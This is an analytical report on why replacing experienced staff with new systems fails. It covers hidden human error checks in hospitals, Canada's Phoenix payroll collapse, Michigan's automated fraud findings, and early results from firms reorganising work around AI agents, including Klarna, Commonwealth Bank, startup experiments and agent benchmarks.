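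The Boston hospitals' defence against drug allergies shows how several checks can fail together. Staff at one hospital had to check for allergies at every stage, from the doctor's order to the nurse's final look at the medication record. But pharmacists knew only of allergies that appeared in the orders, and staff often failed to write them at the top of the order sheet. Leape and colleagues explained how every check could fail if that note was missing and a covering doctor phoned in an order to a new nurse. About a third of the orders for drugs to which patients had known allergies got through the checks.

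People may also catch a larger share of the errors the software misses than of errors overall, because they have different information. A rule can test whether a dose is within the normal range, while a nurse can see that the patient is unusually drowsy. If each person catches 70% of the errors left by earlier checks, only about seven errors escape under the old process, and removing both people multiplies that number by 11.

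The value of an informal check therefore depends on which errors it catches, which the overall catch rate does not show. If a firm tests an experienced clerk on a random batch of wrong orders and she spots half of them, it still does not know whether she would spot half of the ones its software misses. The same uncertainty arises when a person reviews work that an AI agent has already checked.

### Counting what no process map shows

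A process map records who is supposed to do what, and in what order. *Effects of CPOE on ICU Workflow*, an observational study of an intensive care team, found that a new ordering system increased the work of coordination and created opportunities for new errors. It attributed these problems partly to the designers' assumption that staff carry out an order as a linear sequence of steps. On a map based on the same assumption, a nurse who stops to question a dose appears to be delaying the next step.

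Informal checks also leave little trace when they succeed, because after a phone call and a correction, the file contains a correct order. Staff may not mention such calls to a redesign team, because they consider them ordinary helpfulness or because describing the mistake would embarrass a colleague. Interviews with managers will not reveal the calls either if managers hear as little as they did in the hospitals that Tucker and Edmondson studied.

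Shadowing people through their shifts can reveal checks that nobody has thought to report, but it takes many hours. Tucker and Edmondson's 239 hours of observation yielded about five cases of a nurse correcting someone else's error, or one in every 48 hours. A narrower search is more productive. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2014) concentrated on ten categories of high-risk drugs in two surgical intensive care units, and combined open observation with a review of patients' charts. People may work more carefully when they are watched, which is one reason to look at the records too.

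A log of corrections costs less and can run for longer. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2019) describes one at a women and children's hospital in Xiamen, China. Pharmacists who found a faulty prescription sent it to a particular computer, where another pharmacist recorded it. Those pharmacists were assigned to check prescriptions. To record catches by people who weren't, a firm would have to ask everyone who handles an order to note what they corrected, and make the note quick enough to write that they would do it.

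Such a log will still be incomplete. Leape told Relias Media, in *Doctors make more med errors than nurses*, that self-reports and spot checks probably give a deceptively low error rate. Changes in the total are also hard to interpret, because a fivefold rise in safety reports could mean more errors, more willingness to report them, or both. Confidentiality helps, as it did in Boston, and people would soon stop reporting mistakes if a firm used the log to judge individuals.

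Neither method shows how many errors nobody noticed. A firm can estimate that by seeding errors, which means planting known mistakes and counting how many get through. Suppose it adds 50 wrong orders for fictitious customers. If the software stops 30 and staff stop 15, five get through, and the firm can estimate what share of errors each kind of check catches. It can also give all 50 to each checker separately and see whether they miss the same ones, which tests the assumption of independence directly.

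Seeding has its own bias, because people can plant only the kinds of errors they have thought of. The best errors to plant are therefore the ones that staff noticed during shadowing or wrote in the log. A hospital would have to use fictitious patients and make sure that no planted order led to a real dose. The firm also has to do all this before the cutover, while the old process is still running and the people who catch its mistakes can still be observed.

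## What happened when the people who corrected errors left before the new system worked?

Canada's federal government began breaking up the teams that corrected its payroll errors four years before Phoenix, the software that replaced them, went live in 2016. A year after the launch, about half of federal employees had a mistake in their paycheque. Auditors reconstructed what happened in more detail than anyone has for Hershey or FoxMeyer, because they could read senior officials' emails and analyse the database of pay requests.

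### What the pay advisers did

In 2009 the Canadian government paid 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies through a 40-year-old system. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), about 2,000 pay advisers in the departments processed pay, advised employees and corrected errors. They did by hand much of what newer software would do automatically. More than 105 collective agreements and other contracts had produced over 80,000 pay rules, and nurses, prison officers and Coast Guard crews had complicated shift rules of their own.

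Departments also often sent in information late. A manager might ask someone to fill a more senior post for a few weeks and submit the paperwork afterwards, and somebody then had to work out what the person was owed. Phoenix needed a new employee's details on the first day of work, but the government found in early 2017 that they were arriving 8 to 10 days late on average. The old arrangement had presumably coped with such delays because an adviser handled the late forms and worked out the pay.

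The advisers' job description included correcting errors, unlike that of the nurses who questioned other people's orders, so the planners could hardly have overlooked this work. They still treated the advisers mainly as an expense. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, planned to cut 1,200 adviser posts in 46 departments and open a pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, with 460 advisers and 90 support staff. The other 55 departments would keep their 800 or so advisers but use the same new software. The government expected to save about $70 million a year (all Canadian figures are in Canadian dollars), mostly by employing fewer advisers.

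The savings depended on how many employees each adviser could look after. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) puts the average before the change at 184. The department expected 200 once the work was centralised and 400 once Phoenix was running. In July 2015, six months after Miramichi finished hiring, its advisers managed about 150 each. Many were new to the job because experienced advisers had not moved there.

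The starting figure of 184 employees per post may be too high. The 46 departments had about 184,000 employees, or about 153 for each of the 1,200 posts, which is close to what the Miramichi staff achieved. If so, the newcomers were not much slower than the people they replaced, and the main mistake was expecting anyone to handle 400. The department didn't lower that target or hire more advisers. The centre already had 92,000 employees' files, about 23,000 more than it could manage, and the department sent it another 92,000.

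### No staff left for a delay

In 2012 IBM, which was building the software, estimated that it would cost $274 million, against an approved budget of $155 million. The executives running the project removed or postponed more than 100 functions rather than ask for more money. One was the processing of retroactive pay, which was essential because departments submitted paperwork late. The executives also skipped some testing, cut the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two, and never recalculated the expected savings.

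Auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions planned for Phoenix's launch and found 30 missing. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. The department responsible for Phoenix had planned to pilot it in a single department but cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because of major defects and because rescheduling it would have delayed the launch. It had asked only six departments to help with final testing, although departments knew far more than the project team about complicated pay.

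In February 2016, less than two weeks before the launch, the consulting firm Gartner advised the government to start with a few departments that had simple pay and to keep the old system running in parallel. Parallel running suits payroll for the same reason it suits invoices like FoxMeyer's. But it requires someone to enter each change twice, and the government had already cut the jobs of many of the people who could have done that.

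Officials used the shortage of pay advisers as an argument for going ahead. In January, just after 14 departments and agencies had raised serious concerns, officials told a meeting of more than 30 senior civil servants that postponing Phoenix would be risky, partly because the government lacked the money and the pay advisers to keep the old system going. Cutting staff on the assumption that Phoenix would arrive on time had made it harder to delay the launch until the system was ready.

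The department's top official relied on the Phoenix project's own executives, who told him in February that everything was ready. An outside firm had also reviewed the project's readiness but had interviewed only people working on it. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

### How the backlog fed itself

The auditors counted the unprocessed pay requests at Miramichi, which range from a change of address to a claim for missing wages.

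| Date | Stage | Employees waiting | Requests waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Miramichi has finished hiring | 15,480 | 41,774 |
| January 2016 | Last month before the launch | 35,912 | 95,589 |
| April 2016 | All departments are on Phoenix | 72,182 | 206,223 |
| June 2017 | 14 months later | 152,517 | 494,534 |

The queue more than doubled in the year before launch, while the old software was still calculating everybody's pay. Some of that growth came from departments still transferring their files, but the auditors also blamed centralisation itself, and the advisers in Miramichi were already complaining of overwork.

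After the launch, several problems reinforced each other. Entering certain data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so the department locked advisers out of parts of the system for about five working days in every ten. Other departments were supposed to review paycheques before they went out, but often got access only in the evening or at weekends, at short notice. Any wrong payment they missed became a new request in the queue. In the auditors' survey, advisers said they had too little training and often had to re-enter requests without knowing why Phoenix had rejected them.

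Delays then caused more errors. If a promotion takes three months to process, the employee gets about six wrong paycheques. A parent whose leave nobody has recorded may keep receiving a full salary and later have to pay it back. Late entry or processing causes about 70% of overpayments, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. Late requests also take longer to process correctly, because someone has to work out the right pay for every period since the change took effect.

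An invented example shows why this is so hard to reverse. Suppose a pay office receives 10,000 requests a month and loses enough staff that it can process only 9,000. If waiting does no harm, the backlog grows by 1,000 a month and reaches 12,000 after a year. Now suppose that every ten requests left over at the end of a month lead to one extra request in the next, such as a complaint or an overpayment to recover. The backlog after *n* months is then

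1,000 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1

which is about 21,400 after one year and 88,500 after two. Rehiring the lost staff after the first year would not be enough, because the office would be receiving about 12,100 requests a month by then and could process only 10,000. To shrink the backlog, it would need more people than it had before the cuts.

Canada's backlog did not accelerate in this way. It grew by about 20,000 requests a month after April 2016 and levelled off in May and June 2017, while the department was adding staff. But the government ended up needing more people than it had cut. The auditors counted nearly 1,400 employees it had hired, reassigned or planned to add, on top of the 550 in Miramichi, to repair a process that was supposed to eliminate 650 posts. Some of them were trainees in the departments that had lost their advisers.

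The department took four months to recognise that the pay problems were serious. It believed at first that staff were mostly using Phoenix incorrectly, and it did not track the error rate because it considered the causes too varied to measure. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada estimated the rate from a sample and found that the share of employees with an error in their pay rose from 30% in April 2016 to 51% a year later. By June 2017 the government owed $228 million to 51,000 people, and 59,000 others owed it $295 million.

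### Ten years of repairs

The queue peaked in January 2018 at more than 600,000 by the department's count. By March 2026 it had fallen to 206,000, of which 92,000 had been waiting for over a year. The department had planned to clear those older cases by then. In the preceding four weeks, its staff processed 104,000 transactions, about three quarters of them (79,000) by hand, although the system was bought to automate payroll.

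The department reports that pay was 98.4% accurate at the end of 2025, but the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay (the extra pay for temporarily filling a higher post) during 2024–25. Both figures could be right if the department counts payments and the auditors count people. If errors fell at random on 1.6% of payments, about a third of employees would have at least one error in a year of 26 paydays. About two thirds of the errors that the auditors examined came from wrong data entry and the rest from delay.

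The total cost is harder to establish. In June 2025 a senior official said that fixing the problems had cost taxpayers more than $5 billion, according to CFJC Today's *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025). That is about 70 years of the government's forecast savings. The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25* puts spending in that year at $937.5 million, but this includes payroll costs the government would have paid under any system.

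The preliminary estimate for the replacement, a commercial package called Dayforce, is $4.2 billion, excluding what individual departments will spend on moving to it. The government plans to begin with three organisations in 2027 and move the rest in groups. Phoenix will keep paying everyone who has not yet moved. The phased move limits how many people a fault can affect, but it is parallel running only if the same employees' pay also goes through both systems.

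The government is taking some of the same risks again. It has been slow to simplify the pay rules, so the vendor is building extensions to handle them. In January 2026 the department brought the completion date forward from 2034 to March 2031, partly to shorten the time it pays for two systems. That leaves less time to test the new system and clear old errors. The government is also cutting jobs again, and every departure needs its own pay calculations. PIPSC, a union of government professionals, warns that the extra work could increase the backlog again.

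### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The US state of Michigan automated a more dangerous decision. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that could decide without human review that someone had committed benefit fraud. Press accounts say the agency also cut about 400 jobs, roughly a third of its staff, around that time.

A federal appeals court described the method in a 2019 ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. In some cases it spread a person's wages for a three-month period evenly over the weeks, so someone who had lost a job halfway through appeared to have been earning while on benefits. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that former claimants no longer had reason to open. If they did not answer in time, it recorded fraud.

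The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. The agency stopped making these decisions by computer alone in August 2015. When the state first reviewed 22,427 of these cases, it found no fraud in 93% of them. A wider review, reported in 2017, found that about 85% of roughly 40,000 decisions made entirely by computer were wrong. The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

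The 2017 review also covered about 22,600 decisions in which an employee had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. That is half the error rate of the computer alone, which suggests that people helped, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so employees may have received clearer ones. An error rate of 44% is also far too high for findings of fraud. An employee working from the same averaged wages and unanswered questionnaire that the software used is likely to make the same mistake, and discovering it would take a phone call to the claimant or the employer.

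### Would keeping the staff have helped?

Keeping more staff in Michigan would have helped little if the agency had still let the computer issue findings by itself. The faults were in the rules, which treated a failure to respond as proof of guilt and an average as an actual figure, and in the decision to act on the results without checking them. More experienced employees might have noticed sooner that the findings made no sense, but these figures don't show whether those employees would have had the authority to stop the findings.

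The evidence for Phoenix is stronger, though it also has a large gap. All 101 departments moved to the same software within two months, but 46 had lost their advisers and 55 had kept them. The departments that kept them had roughly 130 employees per adviser, compared with the 400 planned for Miramichi. Comparing the two groups' backlogs would come close to isolating the effect of losing the advisers. But the 55 departments had no figures for their backlogs, and the government was still collecting those figures when the audit ended in June 2017.

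The auditors examined seven departments that used Phoenix, two of which processed their own pay. All seven had serious difficulty sending accurate information on time, and error rates rose across the government. Keeping the advisers would therefore not have prevented the failure. Phoenix could not process retroactive pay or automatically handle many shift patterns, and it would have rejected requests no matter who entered them.

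But experienced staff could have done more of that work by hand, as they had before, and fewer requests would have waited in a queue and caused new errors. Some departments kept using their older systems. The prison service, which had more than 7,000 officers on shifts, adapted its old scheduling system to send data to Phoenix, and Statistics Canada kept its existing pay system for the temporary staff it hired for the 2016 census.

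Arianne Reza, who now runs the department, blamed the failure on underestimating how hard it was to change the software and the organisation of the work at the same time. That is fair, but the government had four years between starting to centralise and launching Phoenix. It could have first tested whether Miramichi could handle 200 files per adviser, then whether Phoenix could raise that number in a few departments, and closed posts only as the results came in. The auditors also made the point about testing Miramichi.

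Better management was also necessary. The executives who ignored the test results would probably have ignored warnings from 1,200 advisers too, but they could not have argued that the old system had too few people to continue. Most of the forecast saving of $70 million a year came from employing fewer advisers, so keeping all of them for another year would have cost no more than about that amount, whereas the government spent at least $145 million on repairs in the first year after the launch.

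## What have firms that rebuilt work around agents seen so far?

Firms now rebuilding work around AI agents have some early results, and the gains look real. Canada's government had no such results when it decided how many pay advisers it could do without, because nobody had used the new software yet. But the best evidence on AI agents comes from very small companies and from customers of a firm that sells AI. Large firms that cut experienced staff have published much less about how the work went afterwards.

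### Startups that learned how others had done it

The clearest gains come from an experiment that Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning ran with 515 startups (*Mapping AI into Production*, 2026). It took place during a three-month online programme organised by the business school INSEAD. Every startup received about $25,000 in credits for AI services and a three-hour technical class each week.

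The researchers randomly assigned 260 firms to spend one further hour a week on standard entrepreneurship lessons, such as how to describe an ideal customer. The other 255 spent the hour studying companies that had reorganised their work around AI. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes some of these cases. FazeShift collects unpaid bills for other firms, a process that usually had eight steps and required clerks to carry data between a spreadsheet, an accounting program and a bank's website. FazeShift had AI run the whole sequence and left people only the exceptions it flagged. The founder of Ranger, a software testing company, first did the testing by hand, learned which steps were routine, and then automated them.

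By the end, firms that had studied these cases had found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, compared with 6.1 in the other group. They had completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to have won paying customers, and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment than the other group and about as much labour.

This randomized design is far stronger than any in the re-engineering record because it spreads well-run firms evenly between the groups. Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that only 1.6% of the startups dropped out.

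The researchers randomly assigned lessons on what other companies had done, and each firm then decided whether to redesign anything. Nielsen, a specialist in user interfaces, nevertheless wrote that startups "that redesigned end-to-end workflows" earned 90% more than their peers, and Davenport quoted the sentence in May 2026. Some firms that received the lessons presumably reorganised nothing, and some that didn't probably reorganised anyway, so the 90% is the effect of the lessons. The effect of redesign itself could be larger, or the lessons could have helped partly by giving founders better product ideas.

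The gains were also concentrated among the most successful firms. This can raise the average even if most firms gain nothing. Suppose, in an invented and exaggerated example, that 90 of 100 startups earn $1,000 each and the other ten earn $41,000 each, for an average of $5,000. If the lessons do nothing for the 90 but raise the top ten to $86,000 each, the average becomes $9,500, or 1.9 times as high. Revenues in the programme were small enough for a few firms to affect the average this much. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, highlights a startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks.

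Ten weeks is also too short to reveal most of the problems that made the re-engineering projects of the 1990s fail. The median startup had four people, who could still question each other's work. It had no old process to switch off and no veteran staff whose knowledge it could lose. The experiment therefore tests redesign where the main hazards of re-engineering barely exist. The results also don't support cutting jobs, since the better-performing group wanted as many workers as the other.

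The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable ones, with shares of entry-level workers and managers about 15% lower. The study compares different firms, and the founders of the AI startups may have wanted small, senior teams regardless of AI.

### Fifty-eight customers of one AI company

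Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers a much wider range of businesses, including manufacturers, law firms, truckers and hedge funds, but its method is weaker. Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and collected about 300 uses of AI. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety, so the proportions in the sample do not describe the economy.

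Interviewees tended to rate AI as most valuable where the company had also reorganised jobs. Some companies had merged the work of product managers, designers, programmers and testers into one role. Others had one person look after a customer from the first sales contact onwards, a role close to the case manager at Mutual Benefit Life. At a construction company, project managers used to phone every site each morning and write a daily report for clients. An agent now does that, and the managers spend the time discussing harder problems with the clients.

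The link between value and reorganisation is suggestive, but the interviewees reported both. Someone who has just reorganised a department has a motive to think it was worth doing. A firm is also more likely to rebuild jobs around a use of AI that already works. And since everyone in the sample was still a Claude customer, the study leaves out any firm that tried Claude, saw no benefit and cancelled. Ozcelik's list of large companies had the same gap.

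The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports that, among uses whose benefits interviewees described, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly helped employees, mostly by relieving them of tedious work. In the 1990s, by contrast, companies told pollsters they were re-engineering mainly to cut costs.

Only two of the 58 companies had dismissed people because AI had eliminated their jobs, though five had removed employees who refused to use it. Two thirds were hiring less. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that most of these expected to grow without adding people, and that about a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies had hired more, mainly to introduce the AI tools.

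The small number of layoffs understates how many workers and how much knowledge these firms lost. Nine companies had cut outside contractors, many of them abroad, and one financial firm had dropped more than 100 offshore data and software workers. None of these people would appear in a count of American layoffs. When an experienced employee resigns and isn't replaced, the firm also loses what that person knew, just as it would by dismissing them. But resignations come one at a time, which gives colleagues a chance to notice what has stopped working.

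Some uses brought no benefit. An equipment maker found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had no support staff who spoke them. Like Frito Lay in the 1990s, it had improved one part of its work without changing the parts that had to change with it. The operations director of a law firm planned to build a recruitment tool with AI, but dropped the plan because someone would have to maintain the tool and ready-made software cost $30 to $100 a month. At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that AI-generated financial forecasts rested on out-of-date assumptions. The discovery was lucky, and agents make this kind of mistake when they receive wrong data.

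The interviews also show how redesigning work around agents can make employees less willing to share their tacit knowledge. To replace an expert's work, a company usually needs the expert to write the agent's instructions and judge its results. One employee compared cooperating to building his own coffin. A paralegal at a law firm, whose AI-drafted letters were better than his colleagues', refused to explain his method to anyone. Xerox's technicians had shared their best fixes in Eureka for recognition, but nobody planned to use those tips to replace them.

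At one of the law firms, AI could write first drafts of some documents, so junior lawyers would no longer learn by writing them. The firm's sensible solution is to have juniors and seniors revise the AI's drafts together.

Anthropic's study of itself, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per sales representative and processed more contracts as agents spread through it. Individual employees' output also rose after they adopted new tools, so better hiring alone cannot explain the gains, though employees may have adopted the tools just as their workload was rising. By August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and staff had begun building tools to keep track of them. An AI developer with money, expert staff and early access to its own models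 is about the most favourable case possible, and more code does not always mean better products.

### The figures for failure

Most writers who describe disappointments cite one of four numbers, which come from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, the research organisation RAND, the technology analysts Gartner and the outsourcing company Genpact.

| Figure | Source | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
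| 95% | NANDA, 2025 | Organisations that had not successfully put a custom-built AI tool into use |
| More than 80% | RAND, 2024 | Other people's estimates of how many AI projects fail |
| More than 40% | Gartner, 2025 | A forecast of agent projects that firms will cancel by the end of 2027 |
| 51% | Genpact, 2026 | AI initiatives that did not deliver the expected value |

NANDA's 95% failure rate is the most quoted figure and the most misleading. NANDA asked organisations how far they had got with custom AI tools. About 60% had considered one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. Most of the 95% had therefore never started a pilot that could fail. Of the organisations that did run a pilot, one in four succeeded, which is still a poor rate but much better than one in twenty.

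Nielsen objects that the researchers wanted to see an effect on profit within about six months, when large changes in a company's technology normally take 12 to 18. The re-engineering panels support his point, since returns fell in the year a project began. He also notes that general-purpose AI did much better in the same study: half of the organisations had piloted it, and four in five of those had succeeded.

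Nielsen concludes from the experiment with startups that firms should redesign whole workflows. In NANDA's data, however, tools that people could fit into their existing work succeeded far more often than tools that a company had to build into a process. Ozcelik's results also favored narrow projects over broad ones. Success with a chatbot is easier to achieve and probably worth less, so the comparison is not a reason to avoid redesign. It does suggest that more ambitious projects carry more risk, as they did in the re-engineering era.

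RAND's 2024 report mentioned in its introduction that, "by some estimates", more than 80% of AI projects fail. RAND did not measure that rate itself. It interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects go wrong, which is useful but could not have produced a failure rate. The report also came out before many firms were using agents.

Gartner's number is a prediction, and its deadline is still a year away. Even if it comes true, cancellation is often the least harmful way for a project to fail. Phoenix would have done far less harm if someone had cancelled it in 2015.

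Genpact's figure is the closest to the re-engineering surveys because it compares results with what the firm expected. About half of initiatives fell short, which is also a reasonable estimate for re-engineering projects. But Genpact sells help with this problem, and some of the initiatives that fell short may still have been worthwhile, like Pacific Bell's re-engineering project.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a more neutral survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, found milder results. More than half of the firms had invested in AI, and labour productivity had risen, though by different amounts across sectors. These gains are the executives' own estimates and cover every use of AI, including those that left the work as it was.

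### Klarna keeps its cuts and hires some people back

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known example of a firm that replaced people with AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time human agents and that customers were as satisfied as before. The assistant resolved requests in under two minutes, down from 11, and 25% fewer customers came back with the same problem.

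The 700 figure is a calculation, not a count of people who left. At about 160 working hours a month, 700 human agents would have had roughly three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Even though human agents can handle more than one chat at once, the assistant must have been taking over mostly simple requests. Automating those would be reasonable, and it leaves the human agents with a harder mix of cases than before.

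In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. He wanted customers to be able to reach a person whenever they chose. Klarna began a pilot in which people such as students and rural residents would answer customers remotely, on flexible hours. These were a new kind of worker for Klarna, so the contractors whose work the assistant had taken over did not necessarily get it back.

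Klarna never switched the AI off, although many commentators treated its reversal as proof that the AI had failed. In November 2025 the company said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved it $60 million. Its own workforce had shrunk from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900, mostly because it did not replace people who left. Those cuts have lasted, and Klarna regards them as a success, but it gave up the idea that customers could do without people altogether. The figures all come from the company, which was preparing to go public for much of this period and had good reason to look efficient.

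### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 jobs in its call centre because a new AI voice system was answering some customers' calls. It said the system had cut calls to staff by 2,000 a week. The bank later had to reverse its decision completely.

The Finance Sector Union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the redundancies, admitting that it had not properly considered everything relevant to whether the jobs were needed. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to another role at the bank or leave.

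The bank should have questioned its own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week, which is only about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 people. If every call had taken 20 minutes, including the notes afterwards, the saving would have been about 670 hours a week, or the work of roughly 18 people. Some of the 45 may have had other duties, and the bank may have expected calls to fall further. Either way, it cut the jobs based on what it hoped the system would do, as Canada's government had, though the bank's mistake affected 45 people and took weeks to undo.

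The reversal was easy because the people were still there. They could also go to a tribunal, and their union could see the overtime rosters. A firm that lets contractors go or leaves posts empty gets no such warning.

### The reviewers who would not work twice as fast

In a less obvious case of trouble from Anthropic's 2026 interviews, a company introduced an agent to check documents against its approval rules. The company expected each human reviewer to get through twice as much work and cut its planned reviewer hiring for the following year by more than 90%.

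According to Huxiu, managers then found that the agent was capable enough but the reviewers did not want to do twice the work. Some could finish a review in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Management was considering gift cards as an incentive. If the slower reviewers do not speed up, documents will pile up with no additional staff coming to help. Miramichi's managers had the same problem on a larger scale.

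Or the ten-minute reviewers may be the careful ones. The company can find out only by checking what the two-minute reviewers let through, and rewarding speed with a gift card would make that check more urgent.

Surveys of managers suggest that regret is common among those who cut jobs because of AI. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, 39% of business leaders said they had made employees redundant because of AI. Of those, 55%, or about one in five of all the leaders surveyed, said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. But when Visier, another workforce software company, examined the records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, it found that employers later rehired only about 5% of the people they had laid off.

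Visier counted layoffs for every reason, so the rehiring rate after AI layoffs could be higher. A firm can also fill an old job with someone new, as Klarna did. Still, the records show little sign that laid-off workers are returning in large numbers. A firm that made a mistake in cutting jobs seems more likely to accept it, or to hire someone cheaper, than to rehire the same people.

### How many firms have redesigned anything?

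All these results come from a small group, because few firms have rebuilt whole processes. In a survey for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage work, but only 16% used them for cross-team or end-to-end processes. A 2026 study cited in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) found that 11% of companies in the S&P 500 had AI deeply integrated in their business processes. Neither figure measures redesign, since a firm can run an agent across three departments without changing any forms or approvals.

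Consultants and academics both describe firms applying AI to work they have not redesigned. Bain's *AI Won't Transform Your Go-to-Market Until You Transform the Work*, a survey of 1,125 sales and marketing leaders, found that more than 90% of commercial teams were experimenting with AI but only a few were redesigning their work. Bain, which sells redesign, says those few did far better. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a three-year study of more than 50 companies by MIT's Industrial Performance Center, found that firms in very different industries had aimed generative AI at the same few problems, including annoying bottlenecks that kept people from the work they valued. Removing such a bottleneck is useful, but it is what Hammer called paving the cow path, or automating a process without redesigning it.

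Davenport's explanation is that most companies, especially American ones, don't know what their processes are, who is responsible for them or how well they work. Implementing a large new process can then take many months and many millions of dollars. Laying people off and crediting the technology, which he calls "AI washing", is much easier.

Outsiders can't easily prove that a particular layoff belongs in this category, because companies make similar announcements whether they have redesigned their work or only say they have. One useful sign is whether the company can name the process that changed. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both could, and outsiders could check at least some of what they said.

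Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, published much less evidence that outsiders could check. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs because AI tools allowed much smaller teams to do the work. He said the business was strong and that he preferred one large cut to a series of small ones as the technology improved. Like Pacific Bell, Block announced how many jobs it would cut before it described how the work would be redesigned.

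Block's cut could also be described as undoing part of a hiring spree. The company had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, grew very quickly after that, and still had just under 6,000 after the cut. Dorsey may turn out to be right about small teams, and programmers, who make up much of Block's staff, are among the workers agents help most.

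## Are agents different enough from 1990s software to escape the same failures?

The results so far come mostly from small firms over short periods, so they cannot show whether rebuilding work around agents will go wrong as re-engineering and ERP systems sometimes did. But we can still ask whether agents remove each cause of those earlier failures. Agents handle unexpected cases much better than the old software did, and firms can now replace a bad program far sooner. However, agents make kinds of mistakes that ERP systems did not, and they do nothing to stop managers cutting staff too early.

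### Exceptions that stopped the old software

Hershey's order system could not offer customers chocolate from a spare room that nobody had set up as a storage location. The designers of such software have to foresee each kind of case, because the software cannot handle the ones they miss. An agent does not need the case to be set up in advance. If it can read the warehouse's emails, it may find a message about pallets in a spare room, work out that an order could ship from there, and ask someone to confirm.

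The evidence that agents can do work without preprogrammed steps has become much stronger within about a year. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on freelance projects that professionals had already completed for pay, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Every project has its own brief and files, so nobody can program the steps in advance. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to results published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

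A freelance project has a fixed brief and a clear end, unlike most work inside a firm. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test that more closely resembles a job at a firm, in which agents work through a simulated nine-hour day with changing duties and company rules to follow. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

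The research organisation Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models earned 65% of the marks on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two strongest on general benchmarks, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

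An agent that gets two thirds of a job right is far more flexible than an ERP system, but it also fails differently. When an order fell outside an ERP system's rules, the system usually stopped, and the order waited in a queue until somebody looked at it. An agent that misjudges an exception may carry on, so the order looks complete. Old software could fail silently too, as FoxMeyer learned when it lost track of what it had billed.

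### Right once or right every time

An agent that handles an exception correctly today may get the same one wrong tomorrow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and 18 models answered them repeatedly. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeats and variants. The gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points, so a firm cannot judge one model's consistency from another's.

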